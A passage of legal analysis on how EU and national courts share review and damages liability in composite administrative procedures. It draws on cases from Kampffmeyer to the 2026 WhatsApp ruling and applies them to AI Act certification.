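The Commission argued that its mistake was excusable, given the market data it had on 3 October. The Court replied that the fault lay in the misuse of Article 22 and had little to do with misreading data. The Commission also argued that Article 22 was not meant to protect importers. The Court found that the regulation was partly meant to develop free trade between member states, and that this general interest included the interests of the trading firms.

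The Commission's remaining defence was that a supervisory body should be liable only for gross fault. The Court held that the Commission had to examine each protective measure as carefully as the government that adopted it, and bore "independent responsibility" for letting it continue. Jurina noted that this did not settle whether the argument could succeed for a body that only supervises. The Commission might well make the same argument under the AI Act, by describing itself as the supervisor of a notified body that did the testing.

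How much an importer could recover depended on how far the deal had gone by the time the agency refused the licence.

- Some importers had bought maize on 1 October, imported it around January 1964 anyway and paid the levy. Their loss was the levy. But the money had gone to the German treasury, and the Court considered that Germany had collected it in breach of both Community and German law. It told these importers to exhaust every administrative and judicial route to a refund in Germany. Only then would it consider whether any damage remained for the Community to make good.

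- Others had bought maize on 1 October and then cancelled their contracts. They could recover the full cost of cancelling, so far as it was necessary. For lost profit the Court set a ceiling of 10% of the levy they would have paid if they had gone ahead. An importer who would have owed DM 100,000 could thus get at most DM 10,000, whatever the deal might have earned.

- Importers who had applied for licences but had not yet bought any maize got nothing for the profit they had hoped to make, because the deals had never taken concrete form. The Court dismissed six of the fourteen cases outright on this ground.

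The judges justified the 10% ceiling by saying that the purchases were speculative. The dealers knew the French market and could see the Commission's mistake, and by cancelling they avoided the commercial risk of importing. Jurina was not persuaded that the dealers' knowledge explained the ceiling, since those who went ahead with their imports could have spotted the mistake too. He thought the better explanation was that the dealers who cancelled had done nothing to reduce their own loss.

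The Commission also wanted to pay less to anyone who had bought maize after 2.15 p.m. on 1 October, when the agency withdrew the zero rate. The Court refused to make importers prove that they had bought earlier or had not known of the withdrawal. A rate announced in the morning normally held all day, so the Commission had to prove that a particular buyer knew it had been withdrawn.

### Waiting for the German courts

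The Court found the Community liable in principle but would not fix the amount of damages. In the eight remaining cases, it ordered the importers to produce the German courts' decisions on their damages claims against Germany. The national court had to rule on Germany's liability first, because two courts applying different rules might assess the same damage differently and leave an importer with too much or too little compensation.

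If an importer lost DM 50,000 and each court awarded the full sum, the importer would collect DM 100,000. If the second court waits for the first judgment, it can see what the importer has already received. The parents in the hospital example faced the opposite risk, that each court would blame the other defendant.

Jurina accepted this order for the refunds, since it makes sense for whoever holds the money to return it. He rejected it for damages. The Court had just said that the Commission's responsibility was independent, and Jurina thought it ranked equally with Germany's, so he saw no reason for the Community to pay only what Germany did not. The Court also could not divide the loss by degree of fault, because it had no power to judge Germany's conduct. He concluded that each should be liable for the whole sum. André, another German author, had shown in the same year that joint and several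 liability would prevent double payment. Jurina doubted, though, that such liability was a general principle common to the member states' laws.

The rule caused practical difficulties within months. Becher, a grain importer in Bremen, had applied for licences for 27,000 tonnes of maize and said it had signed 13 contracts with French firms on the same day. It claimed DM 603,760.50 in actual losses and DM 664,850 in lost profit. Becher tried to obtain a German judgment, but according to *Opinion of Mr Advocate-General Gand* (Gand, 1967), the German court had suspended the case to wait for the Court of Justice, which would now be waiting for the German court. Becher said that German law did not oblige the German court to resume.

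Even if the German case resumed, it was unclear how far Becher would have to appeal. The Commission insisted on an appeal all the way to the Federal Court. Gand thought this inevitable unless the Commission accepted a lower court's ruling. He also warned that the EU judges might reject a first-instance judgment as insufficient after the deadline for a German appeal had passed. One test case might settle whether Germany was liable, but each importer would still have to go to court to prove its own losses.

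When he advised on *Kampffmeyer*, Gand had opposed making the Community's liability secondary. Becher asked the Court to reconsider that rule, but Gand advised against a change, arguing that importers harmed by the same decision should not be treated differently depending on how quickly their cases moved. The Court repeated its rule three weeks later in *Firma Kurt A Becher v Commission of the European Communities* (1967), more than four years after the agency refused the licences.

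A claimant in this position cannot safely wait for the national case to finish before suing in Luxembourg, because the five-year limit on claims against the EU keeps running. In *Kampffmeyer* the importers had sued in both Germany and Luxembourg, and the Court kept their cases open while they went back to the German courts. This protected them against the time limit, but they had to pay lawyers in two systems.

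### When the Commission gives the order

Germany had chosen to suspend the licences in the maize case, but sometimes the national authority has no choice, as in a dispute over Thai manioc, a root crop. The Community had agreed to admit a limited quantity each year, 5 million tonnes in 1982, at a reduced duty of 6%. National agencies issued the import licences, but Article 7 of the Commission's implementing regulation required them to refuse a licence if the Commission told them by telex that the application did not meet the conditions of the agreement.

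Krohn, a Hamburg feed and grain importer, applied in November 1982 for five licences to import manioc from Thailand, with export certificates that were two to three months old. The Commission had the German agency ask Krohn when the manioc had left Thailand, on which ship, and where it would clear customs. The Commission found the answers insufficient and told the agency to refuse one of the licences. On 23 December the agency refused all five. Krohn challenged the refusal in the Frankfurt administrative court and, while that case was pending, sued the Commission for damages at the Court of Justice in Luxembourg.

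The Commission said Krohn was in the wrong court, or at least had come too early. It had some authority for this. In *Sucrimex* (1980) and *Interagra* (1982), national agencies had followed telexes from the Commission, and the Court had treated the telexes as ordinary cooperation and the national decisions as the only source of the damage. In *Opinion of Mr Advocate General Mancini* (1985), Mancini thought the same reasoning covered Krohn and proposed rejecting the claim, "if only for practical reasons".

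The Court of Justice disagreed in *Krohn & Co. Import-Export v Commission* (1986). It held that Article 7 allowed the Commission to require the agency to refuse a licence, not just to give an opinion. Because the telexes were instructions, the alleged illegality was the Commission's own, even though a German agency had signed the letter.

The Court also held that a claimant may have to exhaust national remedies against a national decision first, but only if those remedies protect the claimant effectively and can make good the damage. Krohn's remedies did not meet that test. Even if the Frankfurt court had annulled the refusal and the agency had issued the licences, several years had passed and licences to import manioc in 1982 would not have repaired the loss, so Krohn would still have had to sue in Luxembourg. Krohn's failure to seek annulment of the telexes did not bar its claim, because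 an action for damages is a separate remedy with its own purpose.

Krohn gained only the right to a hearing. In *Krohn* (1987), the Court of Justice ruled on the substance and found that the Commission had acted lawfully. Krohn admitted that the certificates related to manioc it had already imported under older licences. With new licences, it could have used the same certificates to import the same quantity again, which was what the Commission had wanted to check.

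*Krohn* suggests that responsibility for a joint certificate under the AI Act depends on who had the power to decide, rather than who signed it. If the Commission told a notified body to issue or refuse a certificate, and the body had to obey, the provider could treat the decision as the Commission's. *Krohn* would be harder to rely on if the Commission had merely accepted the body's own conclusions.

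### When the EU rule is defective

A national authority may also do exactly what EU law requires and cause harm because the EU law is wrong. Greek producers of tomato concentrate received Community aid calculated with coefficients that the Commission fixed in a 1983 regulation. A technical error in the coefficients left the producers with too little aid to cover the extra cost of small packs. On 19 September 1985 the Court of Justice annulled the regulation to that extent, in a case brought by Greece. The same day it rejected the producers' claim for damages, because the error was not a serious enough breach.

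Fifteen companies and cooperatives then sued Greece in Athens for the missing aid, and the Athens court asked the Court of Justice whether it could hear the claim. In *Asteris AE and others v Hellenic Republic and European Economic Community* (1988), the Court of Justice replied that national courts can hear claims about harm that national authorities cause when they apply Community law. But a national authority that "merely implemented" a defective Community measure, and was not responsible for the defect, could not be liable on grounds that had already failed against the Community. The companies could sue Greece only for its own wrongful acts.

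In 1986 the Commission had granted the companies additional aid for the 1983/84 season. The Court added that they could still claim for loss beyond that aid, such as loss caused by late payment, if they could point to something Greece itself had done wrong.

The division is fair to the member state, which had no power to correct the coefficients, but it can leave the victim uncompensated. If an EU body makes an error that is unlawful but not serious enough to make the EU liable, and the national authority applies the result correctly, neither owes damages for the error, whichever court the victim chooses.

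### How far the national court still comes first

*Krohn* left in place the reason the Court gave in *Kampffmeyer*, but changed the treatment of national remedies that cannot repair the harm. A claimant need not spend years getting a refusal annulled if the annulment would come too late to be of use. Where a national authority still holds money it should not have collected, the national route remains the natural one, and it can work well, as it did for the binocular importer in *Foto-Frost*.

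*Asteris* implicitly narrows the rule further. When the only fault is in the EU act, a national court cannot award damages on that ground, so there is little point in waiting for its decision.

The case for making a victim wait for a national court's ruling is strongest when an EU body and a national one have both done something wrong and the victim claims the same loss from each. This is also the most likely situation in a careless joint certification. If the man whom the stadium system wrongly matched with a banned supporter can sue the notified body for negligence in his own country, that claim could in principle cover his whole loss, and *Krohn* would probably not excuse him from waiting for the result. He would have a better argument if national law gave him no claim against the body, or perhaps if the body could not pay.

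Even then, *Kampffmeyer* gives the EU courts less reason to delay than the Commission might suggest. The worry about over- and undercompensation concerns only the amount of damages. In 1967 the Court first found the Commission at fault and the Community liable in principle, and postponed only the award. The General Court could do the same for the injured man, who could then negotiate with both defendants knowing whether the Commission was liable.

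Joint and several liability would remove much of the waiting, because one judgment could cover the whole loss. Favi still treated two questions as open in *The Shared Responsibility of Frontex and the Member States*, written while a case against the EU's border agency was pending: which court is competent when an agency and a state cause a single harm, and whether a general principle of EU law could make them jointly and severally liable where no legislation does so.

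## The Berlusconi bank shareholding: which court reviews a two-stage decision

The maize importers wanted money, and two courts could award it for the same loss. Someone who wants a decision struck down may instead find that neither court will review the mistake behind it. Suppose an EU body bases its decision on a national authority's report that contains an error. EU courts have no power over the national authority, and since *Foto-Frost* a national court cannot declare the EU decision invalid. The Court of Justice worked out its answer to this problem mainly in two Italian cases, one about an oil mill and one about a bank.

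### The Ligurian oil mill

In 1988 the company Oleificio Borelli applied to the Community's agricultural fund for aid to build an oil mill in Liguria. The Commission decided on such applications, but could grant one only if the competent national authority, here the region, gave a favourable opinion. Vanhamme (1994), in *Case C-97/91, Oleificio Borelli Spa v. Commission of the European Communities*, recounts that the region supported the project at first, but the Commission gave priority to other projects. When the application came up again in 1990, the region issued a negative opinion, and the Commission had to refuse the aid.

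Borelli asked the Court of Justice to annul both the refusal and the opinion, and to order the Commission and the region to pay damages. In 1992 the Court held that it had no jurisdiction over the region. It also declined to examine the opinion indirectly, as a flaw in the Commission's refusal, because the opinion bound the Commission and any illegality in it could not affect the validity of the refusal. Borelli therefore lost its case against the Commission.

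Only the Italian courts could then review the region's opinion. National courts, like the EU courts, often refuse to hear challenges to a preparatory step, but the Court of Justice held that Italian judges had to review the opinion on the same terms as any final measure of the region, even if Italian procedural rules did not provide for this. The remedy was incomplete because, if Borelli had won in Italy, the region would have had to reconsider, but the Commission's refusal would have remained valid. The money for that year would probably have gone to other projects.

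### One shareholding, two courts

Silvio Berlusconi, the former Italian prime minister, owned most of the holding company Fininvest. Fininvest held about 30% of Mediolanum, which owned a bank, Banca Mediolanum. In August 2013 Berlusconi's conviction for tax fraud became final. Large shareholders in banks must have a good reputation, so in October 2014 the Bank of Italy, the national supervisor, ordered Fininvest to sell its shares above 9.99% and suspended the voting rights attached to them. On 3 March 2016 the Consiglio di Stato, Italy's highest administrative court, annulled the order because the Bank of Italy had applied new rules on reputation to a holding that predated them.

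By then Mediolanum had merged into its subsidiary bank, and Fininvest held its shares in the bank directly. The Bank of Italy and the European Central Bank (ECB) concluded that Fininvest had acquired a "qualifying holding" (usually 10% or more) in a bank and needed permission for it. Fininvest did not apply, so the Bank of Italy opened a procedure on its own initiative and proposed that the ECB oppose the acquisition. The ECB did so on 25 October 2016.

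Fininvest and Berlusconi then asked the General Court in Luxembourg to annul the ECB's decision. They also brought an *azione di ottemperanza*, an action to make an authority comply with a judgment, in Rome, arguing that the Bank of Italy's proposal was void because it violated the ruling of March 2016. The Consiglio di Stato asked the Court of Justice whether an Italian court could hear that action.

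In December 2018 the Court of Justice ruled that the Italian court could not review the Bank of Italy's proposal. The Court's summary of the judgment, *The Court of Justice alone has jurisdiction* (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2018), distinguishes two situations. If a national act binds the EU institution, leaving it little or no discretion, national courts review that act, as in *Borelli*. If the institution decides alone and can depart from the national proposal, the EU courts review the final decision, including any defect in the proposal that could affect the decision's validity, and national courts may not review the proposal. The ECB has exclusive power to decide on qualifying holdings, so only the EU courts could review the Bank of Italy's proposal, whatever kind of action the applicants had brought in Rome.

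The Court allowed only one review partly because two courts might reach different conclusions about the same procedure, especially when the final decision follows the national authority's analysis. It also relied on the duty of sincere cooperation, which obliges the EU and the member states to assist each other. Under that duty, national courts must leave review to the EU courts when the legislature has national authorities prepare a decision for an EU body.

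Advocate General Sánchez-Bordona had reached the same result through the *IBM* rule that nobody can challenge a provisional step separately. *An Administrative Crack in the EU's Rule of Law* (Brito Bastos, 2020) explains that under this rule, the EU courts do not review an unfinished procedure, to avoid deciding a question before the EU administration has taken its position. It would make little sense for a national court to intervene at a stage when the EU courts do not.

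The judgment had precedents in 1990s cases about the European Social Fund. National authorities had proposed cutting a recipient's aid, and the Commission argued that national courts should review the cuts. The EU judges ruled that the Commission was legally responsible for the decision whether or not a national authority had proposed it. They did not say whether national courts could review the proposal, so until 2018 scholars could only guess.

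### Who has the decisive power

Under *Borelli* and *Berlusconi*, the competent court depends on which authority had the power to determine the content of the decision, and above all on whether the national step bound the EU body. Which authority signed last is not conclusive. In some EU funding schemes, a national authority with no discretion formally completes the procedure after the Commission has decided, and Brito Bastos treats the Commission's decision as the final one.

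In two procedures that both end with a Commission decision, challenges to the national assessment go to different courts. In the procedure for protected cheese names, according to Brito Bastos, the Commission has to register a name if the national assessment is positive and nobody objects. A rival producer who thinks the assessment was wrong must therefore go to a national court. For certain detergents, a national authority assesses the risks to health and the environment, but the Commission can reach an entirely different conclusion. A manufacturer who objects to that assessment has to challenge the Commission's decision before the EU courts in Luxembourg and raise the errors there.

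The court that reviews the decision can change within one procedure. Liguria's negative opinion bound the Commission, but its earlier favourable opinion did not, because the Commission was free to prefer other projects and did so. On the logic of the two judgments, Borelli could challenge the negative opinion in Italy, but a competitor objecting to a grant made after a favourable opinion would have to go to the EU courts.

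A small remaining power for the EU body may not be enough to bring the case before the EU courts. Under one quota for maize imports, national authorities decided which traders were eligible, and the Commission checked only whether anyone had cheated by applying in more than one country. Brito Bastos classes this as a procedure in which the national authority decides. That classification fits the Court's wording, which covers cases where the EU body has "limited" discretion as well as none, but the Court has not said how limited the discretion must be.

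### Rules that no court enforces

The single review leaves a gap, which is the subject of Brito Bastos's article. National courts may not review a national authority's non-binding proposal, and EU courts can review it only against EU law. So if the authority breaks a rule that exists only in its own country's law, no court can correct the breach.

His example is a fish farm for a non-native species. If the farm is likely to affect another country's waters, a national authority examines the application and sends the Commission a non-binding draft decision. The EU regulation does not mention any right of local residents or councils to comment, but Portuguese law gives local authorities a right to be heard. If the Portuguese ministry ignores a coastal municipality and the Commission approves the farm, a Portuguese court cannot review the draft, and the EU courts cannot annul the approval over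 a breach of Portuguese law. The same would apply to national rules on committee quorums, when officials must withdraw because of a conflict of interest, or which advisory body the authority must consult.

The Italian scholar Gaja argued in 2000 that the Court of Justice should examine every question relevant to the validity of an EU act, including questions of national law. The Court has extended its powers before, as in *Les Verts* (1986), when it reviewed acts of the European Parliament although the Treaty did not provide for this. Brito Bastos rejects Gaja's argument. The Treaties do not give the Court jurisdiction to apply national law, and he thinks that reading such a power into them would damage EU law itself. The Commission's approval of the fish farm would then be void if the application came from Portugal but valid if it came, on identical facts, from a country whose councils have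 no right to be heard. National law would also be able to invalidate an EU act, which the Court has refused to accept for decades.

Magliari (2022), an administrative lawyer at the University of Trento, reads the 2018 judgment more generously in *Composite procedures and judicial protection*. He points out that the Court called the nature of the applicants' arguments immaterial, and concludes that EU judges can now test the final decision against national law too, including national procedural law. This reading would close the gap, but it infers a lot from a passage whose main purpose was to stop national courts from hearing such cases. The Court did not explain how it would apply the procedural law of 27 countries or mention the uniformity problem that worries Brito Bastos.

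The rest of the Berlusconi litigation did not settle the disagreement. In January 2019, about a month after the ruling, Fininvest and Berlusconi argued for the first time in their Luxembourg case that defects in the Bank of Italy's proposal made the ECB's decision unlawful. The General Court (2022) rejected the argument as too late. It reasoned that a preliminary ruling only declares what the law has always been, so the applicants should have known in December 2016 that they could raise the point. This was harsh, because in 2016 no court had confirmed the rule. Magliari called it a "Pilate's judgment" and added that preliminary rulings can plainly change the law, since the primacy of EU law over national law comes from one.

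The Italian courts had meanwhile followed the Court of Justice's ruling. The Consiglio di Stato declared the compliance action inadmissible in May 2019, and the Supreme Court of Cassation dismissed an appeal in March 2021. The General Court considered whether the March 2016 ruling could prevent the ECB from acting, and held that a final national judgment cannot obstruct an EU institution's exclusive power. But no court examined whether the Bank of Italy had broken Italian law by making its proposal.

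Fininvest and Berlusconi had also argued that the new system deprived them of constitutional review, because the EU courts cannot test the Bank of Italy's acts against the Italian constitution or refer a question to the Italian Constitutional Court, as an Italian judge could. The General Court rejected this argument as late too.

### How large the gap is

The gap is smaller than these cases suggest, because the EU courts can catch many national mistakes by applying EU rules. Lawyers call it "derivative illegality" when a defect in an earlier step makes the final decision unlawful. The clearest example is the right to be heard, which exists in both EU and national law. If the national authority does not hear an affected company and the EU body does not make up for this, the EU courts annul the final decision. But they protect the right only as far as EU law does. If national law also entitles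 the company to an oral hearing, or to comment on a full draft, the EU courts will probably not enforce these extra rights.

In banking the judges go further, because the ECB must apply national laws that implement EU directives, and the General Court checks whether it has done so correctly. Fininvest claimed that Italy had never properly implemented the directive's reputation test. The General Court found that a 2015 Italian decree kept a 1998 ministerial decree in force for the time being, and concluded that the 1998 decree properly implemented the test. Bion, in *EU Court of Justice refers a case concerning ECB's takeover of Banca*, reports that the Court of Justice also rejected a shareholder's argument that the ECB had got its legal basis wrong, which was a provision of an Italian law implementing the EU's bank-rescue directive. Brito Bastos doubts that this kind of review could extend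 to general rules on administrative procedure, which do not implement any banking directive. He knows of no equivalent to the ECB's duty in other fields.

The EU courts might also intervene if the wrong national authority acted. In a 2008 case about the EU's list of terrorist organisations, the General Court examined British legislation and found that the Home Secretary was a "competent national authority". Presumably it could also have found that he was not, although Brito Bastos expects this kind of review to help only in rare and obvious cases.

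Applicants can often present the same grievance as a breach of EU law, as the end of the Berlusconi case shows. In *Fininvest v ECB and Others*, the Court of Justice of the European Union (2024) set aside the General Court's judgment and annulled the ECB's decision. The Court found that Fininvest had held its 30% since 1996. The 2014 order had not reduced the holding, because no shares had been sold, and the merger only changed an indirect holding into a direct one. Fininvest had therefore acquired nothing in 2016, and the ECB had applied the EU rules retroactively. The Consiglio di Stato had made a similar objection to the Bank of Italy's earlier order, but that order applied national rules. The Court did not need to consider the other arguments, and left open whether a breach of national law can ever count.

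The gap therefore affects many procedures but a limited set of rules. Brito Bastos describes procedures in which the national step binds the EU body as extremely rare, so national courts can no longer review most national preparatory steps. But a serious failure, such as not hearing the affected party or not examining the facts, will usually breach EU law too. The rules left without a remedy are mostly additional protections that a country has chosen to give, like the Portuguese councils' right to comment. Brito Bastos would not regard that as minor, because he argues that courts exist to keep authorities within the law as well as to protect individuals, and that a legal limit on an authority means little if no court can enforce it.

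He expects no Treaty amendment soon. EU legislation could regulate the national stage in more detail, so that the EU courts could enforce the rules. But governments might resist, and the EU has no general power to harmonise national administrative law. He also suggests joint review boards of EU and national officials that could apply national law, though he admits that someone would have to review the boards.

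### When a national team tests and the Commission signs

If the Commission in the hospital example is free to disagree with the national authority's report, then under *Berlusconi* every challenge goes to the EU courts. A manufacturer that thinks the national team tested badly cannot ask a national court to review the report. It has to wait for the Commission's refusal, sue within two months, and include its complaints about the testing in its first application, or it loses the right to raise them, as Fininvest did. Medicines are approved in a similar way, with national experts assessing a product before the Commission decides.

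If the law instead gave the national team a veto, a negative report would bind the Commission, as Liguria's opinion did, and the manufacturer would have to challenge it in a national court. A favourable report would not bind the Commission, so the EU courts in Luxembourg would hear any challenge to the approval. The manufacturer and the patients' families could then be in different courts over the same team's work.

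The families probably cannot sue for annulment, so they would need a national court to refer the question of the certificate's validity to the Court of Justice. The Court should then be able to consider the testing. In a French case that Greenpeace brought over a genetically modified organism, it accepted that an irregularity at the national stage could affect the validity of the Commission's decision. But the Advocate General in that case did not see how the Court could find a breach of national law.

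Suppose national law requires a paediatrician on any team testing software for children, while EU law requires only "appropriate" testing. If the team tests without one, the families cannot get the certificate annulled for that reason. They would have to persuade the EU judges that testing without a paediatrician was not appropriate, which is harder than showing that the team didn't have one. If legislators consider a safeguard like this important, they should put it in the EU act.

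Whether the Commission is really free to disagree could become an issue. The ECB has the staff to assess a shareholder itself, and does so. A Commission unit without its own engineers might sign whatever report it received, even though it had full legal power to refuse. Under the case law, the test is legal power, so the EU courts would still have jurisdiction over such an approval.

Under Article 75(1e) of the AI Act, the tester is normally a notified body. If the Commission takes the final decision and can reject the body's findings, it would be odd if the EU courts could not consider errors in the testing. It is less certain that national courts are barred from reviewing the testing. The Court based the prohibition in Berlusconi partly on the duty of cooperation between the EU and the member states, and a private testing company is neither of these.

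*Berlusconi* was about annulling decisions, and its effect on compensation is uncertain. Under *Kampffmeyer*, the families may have to sue the national authority in a national court before the EU courts will fix any damages. The national judge could hardly hold the authority liable for careless testing without judging the report. The judge might say that awarding damages leaves the certificate in force and so does not interfere with the EU courts' review. But if the General Court then upheld the certificate, the two rulings would contradict each other, which is what the Court of Justice wanted to prevent.

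If the national court declined to rule for that reason, the families could rely on *Krohn* to go directly to the EU courts, since they would have no effective remedy at home. They could cite the Social Fund cases on the Commission's responsibility for decisions that a national authority had proposed. Those cases were about annulment, though, and the EU courts might still require a sufficiently serious breach by the Commission itself.

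## The WhatsApp fine: two linked decisions, two courts

In the Berlusconi case, a national authority made a proposal and an EU body took the decision. EU privacy law can reverse the order. An EU body settles disagreements between national regulators, and one of those regulators then issues the decision addressed to the company. After Ireland's regulator fined WhatsApp €225 million in 2021, the company sued in both Ireland and Luxembourg. The Court of Justice did not confirm until February 2026 that WhatsApp could do so.

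### How the one-stop-shop works

Every member state has at least one independent authority that enforces the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, which has applied since 25 May 2018. A company that handles people's data across Europe could in theory face all of these authorities at once. The GDPR gives it one main regulator instead, an arrangement usually called the one-stop-shop. The General Court (2022) set out the steps when it first dealt with WhatsApp's case:

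1. The authority in the country where the company has its main European establishment becomes the lead authority and investigates. Ireland leads for most of the large American technology companies because they have their European head offices there.
2. The lead authority sends a draft decision to the other authorities concerned. They have four weeks to raise a "relevant and reasoned objection". If nobody objects, the draft binds them all.
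3. If the lead authority accepts an objection, it circulates a revised draft, and the others have two weeks to respond. If it rejects the objection, it must refer the dispute to the European Data Protection Board.
4. The Board adopts a binding decision under Article 65 of the GDPR, by a two-thirds majority. The decision covers only the points that the objections raised, and the Board addresses it to the authorities, not to the company.
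5. Within a month, the lead authority adopts a final decision based on the Board's and sends it to the company with the Board's decision attached. The Board then publishes its own decision on its website.

The Board consists of the heads of the national authorities and the European Data Protection Supervisor, who oversees how EU institutions use personal data. The GDPR makes it an EU body with its own legal personality. That avoids the gap Eliantonio found in medicine licensing, where no court will review the acts of a similar group of national representatives. If the AI Office refuses a national authority's request to look into a system, the AI Act provides no equivalent board to settle the disagreement.

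### How the fine grew

Soon after the GDPR took effect, the Irish Data Protection Commission (DPC) received complaints about WhatsApp from users and non-users. In December 2018 it opened a general inquiry on its own initiative, separate from the individual complaints, into whether WhatsApp told people clearly enough what it did with their data, including what it shared with other companies in the Facebook group (now Meta). The investigator reported in September 2019, and in December 2020 the DPC circulated a draft decision proposing fines totalling between €30 million and €50 million.

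Eight authorities objected in January 2021: the German federal authority, the one in Baden-Württemberg, and those of Hungary, the Netherlands, Poland, France, Italy and Portugal. The Irish authority proposed compromises, but only one objection was dropped. The Irish authority rejected the rest and referred the dispute to the Board, with WhatsApp's written comments.

The Board adopted Binding Decision 1/2021 on 28 July. One disputed point was how to treat the contact details of people who did not use WhatsApp. When users gave the service access to their address books, WhatsApp turned non-users' details into a shortened, scrambled form by a process called lossy hashing. The Irish draft had not treated the result as personal data, but the Board did, which made WhatsApp's failure to inform non-users more extensive. The Board also found additional breaches, including one of the GDPR's general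 principle of transparency, and cut the time for compliance from six months to three. It found that the Irish authority had misread some of the criteria for setting fines and told it to raise the total.

Some objectors also wanted a finding that WhatsApp had no lawful basis for using the data, or that it collected more than it needed. The Board declined to find either breach, largely because of how the Irish authority had framed its investigation.

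The Irish authority issued its final decision on 20 August 2021. Where the Board had overruled it, the authority copied the Board's reasons into shaded boxes and drew the required conclusion underneath. It imposed four fines totalling €225 million, the lower end of the new range it had put to WhatsApp. WhatsApp challenged the Irish decision in an Irish court and, on 1 November, asked the General Court to annul the Board's decision.

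### Why the General Court would not hear the case

In December 2022 the General Court dismissed the action as inadmissible without considering whether the Board was right. WhatsApp met the condition of individual concern, which the clementine importer in *Plaumann* had failed to meet, because the Board's decision was about WhatsApp and a form of hashing that only WhatsApp used. It did not meet the condition of direct concern.

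The judges reasoned that the Board's decision was a preparatory step, because it could not be enforced against WhatsApp and only the Irish decision created obligations for the company. They also thought the Irish authority had kept some discretion. It had decided for itself whether WhatsApp was a "controller", responsible for the non-users' data, or was only handling the data on behalf of the user who had shared the address book, and it had set the amount of each fine. The judges did not think they could separate the parts the Board had dictated, because the Irish authority had assessed WhatsApp's practices as a whole. They distinguished this case from those in which the Commission orders a state to recover unlawful aid. The company that received the aid can challenge such an order directly, since the state has nothing left to assess.

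The General Court was also worried about duplication. WhatsApp could argue in Ireland that the Board's decision was invalid, and the Irish court could refer the question to the Court of Justice. If WhatsApp could also sue in the General Court, both EU courts might be considering the same question at once. The judges pointed out that WhatsApp had itself asked the General Court for more time because of its workload in the Irish case.

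Recital 143, part of the GDPR's introductory text, favoured WhatsApp. It says that companies and complainants may seek the annulment of Board decisions that concern them directly and individually. The General Court held that a recital is not binding and cannot override the Treaty.

### What the Grand Chamber decided

WhatsApp appealed, and Germany intervened on the Board's side. In *Opinion of Advocate General Ćapeta* (Ćapeta, 2025), the Court's adviser proposed allowing the appeal and saw the case as an opportunity to explain more generally how the rules on admissibility apply to composite procedures. In *WhatsApp Ireland v European Data Protection Board* (2026), the Court of Justice of the European Union, sitting as a Grand Chamber, largely followed her. On 10 February 2026, it set aside the General Court's order and sent the case back.

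The Court separated two questions that the General Court had treated as one: whether an act can be challenged at all, and whether a particular applicant can challenge it. An act can be challenged if it binds someone outside the body that adopted it, regardless of who is suing. The Board's decision met this test because it bound the Irish authority and all the other authorities concerned.

The *IBM* rule against challenging preparatory steps did not help the Board either. MediaLaws' *Judicial Review in Diagonal Composite Procedures after Case C-97/23* explains that the Court reads the rule as covering measures that do not yet settle the position of the EU body that adopts them (paragraph 69). The Board had ruled on every issue referred to it, so its position was settled. Hessel and Prgomet (2026), in *Zur gerichtlichen Anfechtbarkeit eines verbindlichen Beschlusses des EDSA*, add the Court's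 reason for the rule (paragraph 70), which is that a preparatory step is exempt from separate review only if the applicant can raise its defects when challenging the final decision. Here the Irish authority took the final decision, and the Irish courts could not annul the Board's decision.

The Court accepted that the Board's decision was not the last step, but this did not rule out direct concern as long as the authority carrying it out had no discretion (paragraph 95). Because of the Board's intervention, WhatsApp had to change its contractual relationship with its users (paragraph 98), and the Irish authority could not depart from the Board on the points the Board had settled (paragraph 102). The authority's freedom on other points was irrelevant. For example, it had to raise the fines but could choose by how much.

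This resembles the reasoning in *Krohn*, where the Commission had to answer for its instruction although a German agency had signed the refusal. The effect could reach well beyond privacy law. If the Commission ordered a notified body to refuse a certificate under the AI Act, and the body had to obey, the provider could probably challenge the order itself in Luxembourg. An informal recommendation would be harder to challenge. Hessel and Prgomet think the ruling generally does not cover the Board's guidelines and recommendations, because they are not binding. There may be disputes over acts that fall between binding orders and non-binding recommendations. Peter Craddock, a data protection lawyer quoted in PPC Land's *Europe's top court hands data controllers new weapon against privacy watchdogs*, expects challenges to the Board's opinions to national authorities under Article 64 of the GDPR.

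### Two cases at once

The Court conceded that its ruling "does indeed give rise to two parallel sets of proceedings", but did not regard this as an objection, because the Board's decision and the Irish one are separate acts and it is clear what each covers (paragraph 105). A company that disputes the whole outcome has to divide its arguments between the two proceedings.

| Point in dispute | Who decided it | Where WhatsApp can challenge it |
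|---|---|---|
| Hashed details of non-users are personal data | Board | General Court |
| WhatsApp breached the principle of transparency | Board | General Court |
| WhatsApp must comply within three months | Board | General Court |
| Fines must be higher than €30–50 million in total | Board | General Court |
| WhatsApp is the controller of non-users' data | Irish authority | Irish court |
| Fines come to €225 million in total | Irish authority | Irish court |

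The points overlap in practice, as the General Court had warned. If the Irish judge considered the €225 million fine excessive, the judge could perhaps reduce it to €100 million without contradicting the Board. Reducing it to €40 million would mean rejecting the Board's instruction, which only the EU courts can declare invalid under *Foto-Frost*.

The Court held that if a national court's ruling depends on whether the Board's decision is valid, the duty of sincere cooperation requires the national court to suspend the case until the EU courts have finally decided, or to refer a question to the Court of Justice (paragraphs 106 to 108). The Irish judge could in theory decide a point that doesn't depend on the Board's decision, such as whether WhatsApp was the controller. But the Irish authority set each fine in light of all the breaches it had found, so a judgment on the fines will probably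 have to wait.

MediaLaws contrasts this with *Berlusconi*, where the Court insisted on a single review. The rulings do differ, but they are easier to reconcile than MediaLaws suggests. In *Berlusconi*, the Bank of Italy's proposal was not binding, so there was only one binding act to review. The WhatsApp case involved two binding acts, and neither court could have reviewed both.

The closer precedent is *Borelli*, though there the binding step was national and the final decision was the Commission's. WhatsApp is better placed than Borelli was, because even if Borelli had won in Italy, the Commission's refusal would have stayed in force. The Irish court will wait for the General Court's ruling. If the General Court annuls the Board's decision, the Irish court can act on that when it reviews the fine.

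### The two-month limit

The right to sue in Luxembourg also creates a risk for companies that don't use it in time. In 1994 the Court of Justice decided the case of TWD Textilwerke Deggendorf, a German textile company that had received state aid which the Commission declared unlawful. TWD did not challenge the Commission's decision within the two-month deadline, but did so later in a German court, when the authorities moved to recover the aid. The Court held that this was too late, because TWD could undoubtedly have sued in Luxembourg.

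While the General Court's 2022 order stood, this rule did not threaten companies in WhatsApp's position. They could not sue the Board, so they could challenge its decision in a national court when they appealed against the national fine. Since the February 2026 ruling, such a company would find it hard to deny that it could have sued the Board. If it appeals only in Ireland, the Irish court may have to treat the Board's findings as valid, though the company could still contest whatever the Irish authority had decided for itself.

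The Court counted the deadline for WhatsApp's action from 2 September 2021, when the Board published its decision on its website. The Board had argued that time ran from 13 August, when WhatsApp learned of the decision, which would have made the action too late. The later date is convenient for companies because publication comes after the final national decision, so they will normally have both decisions before time starts to run.

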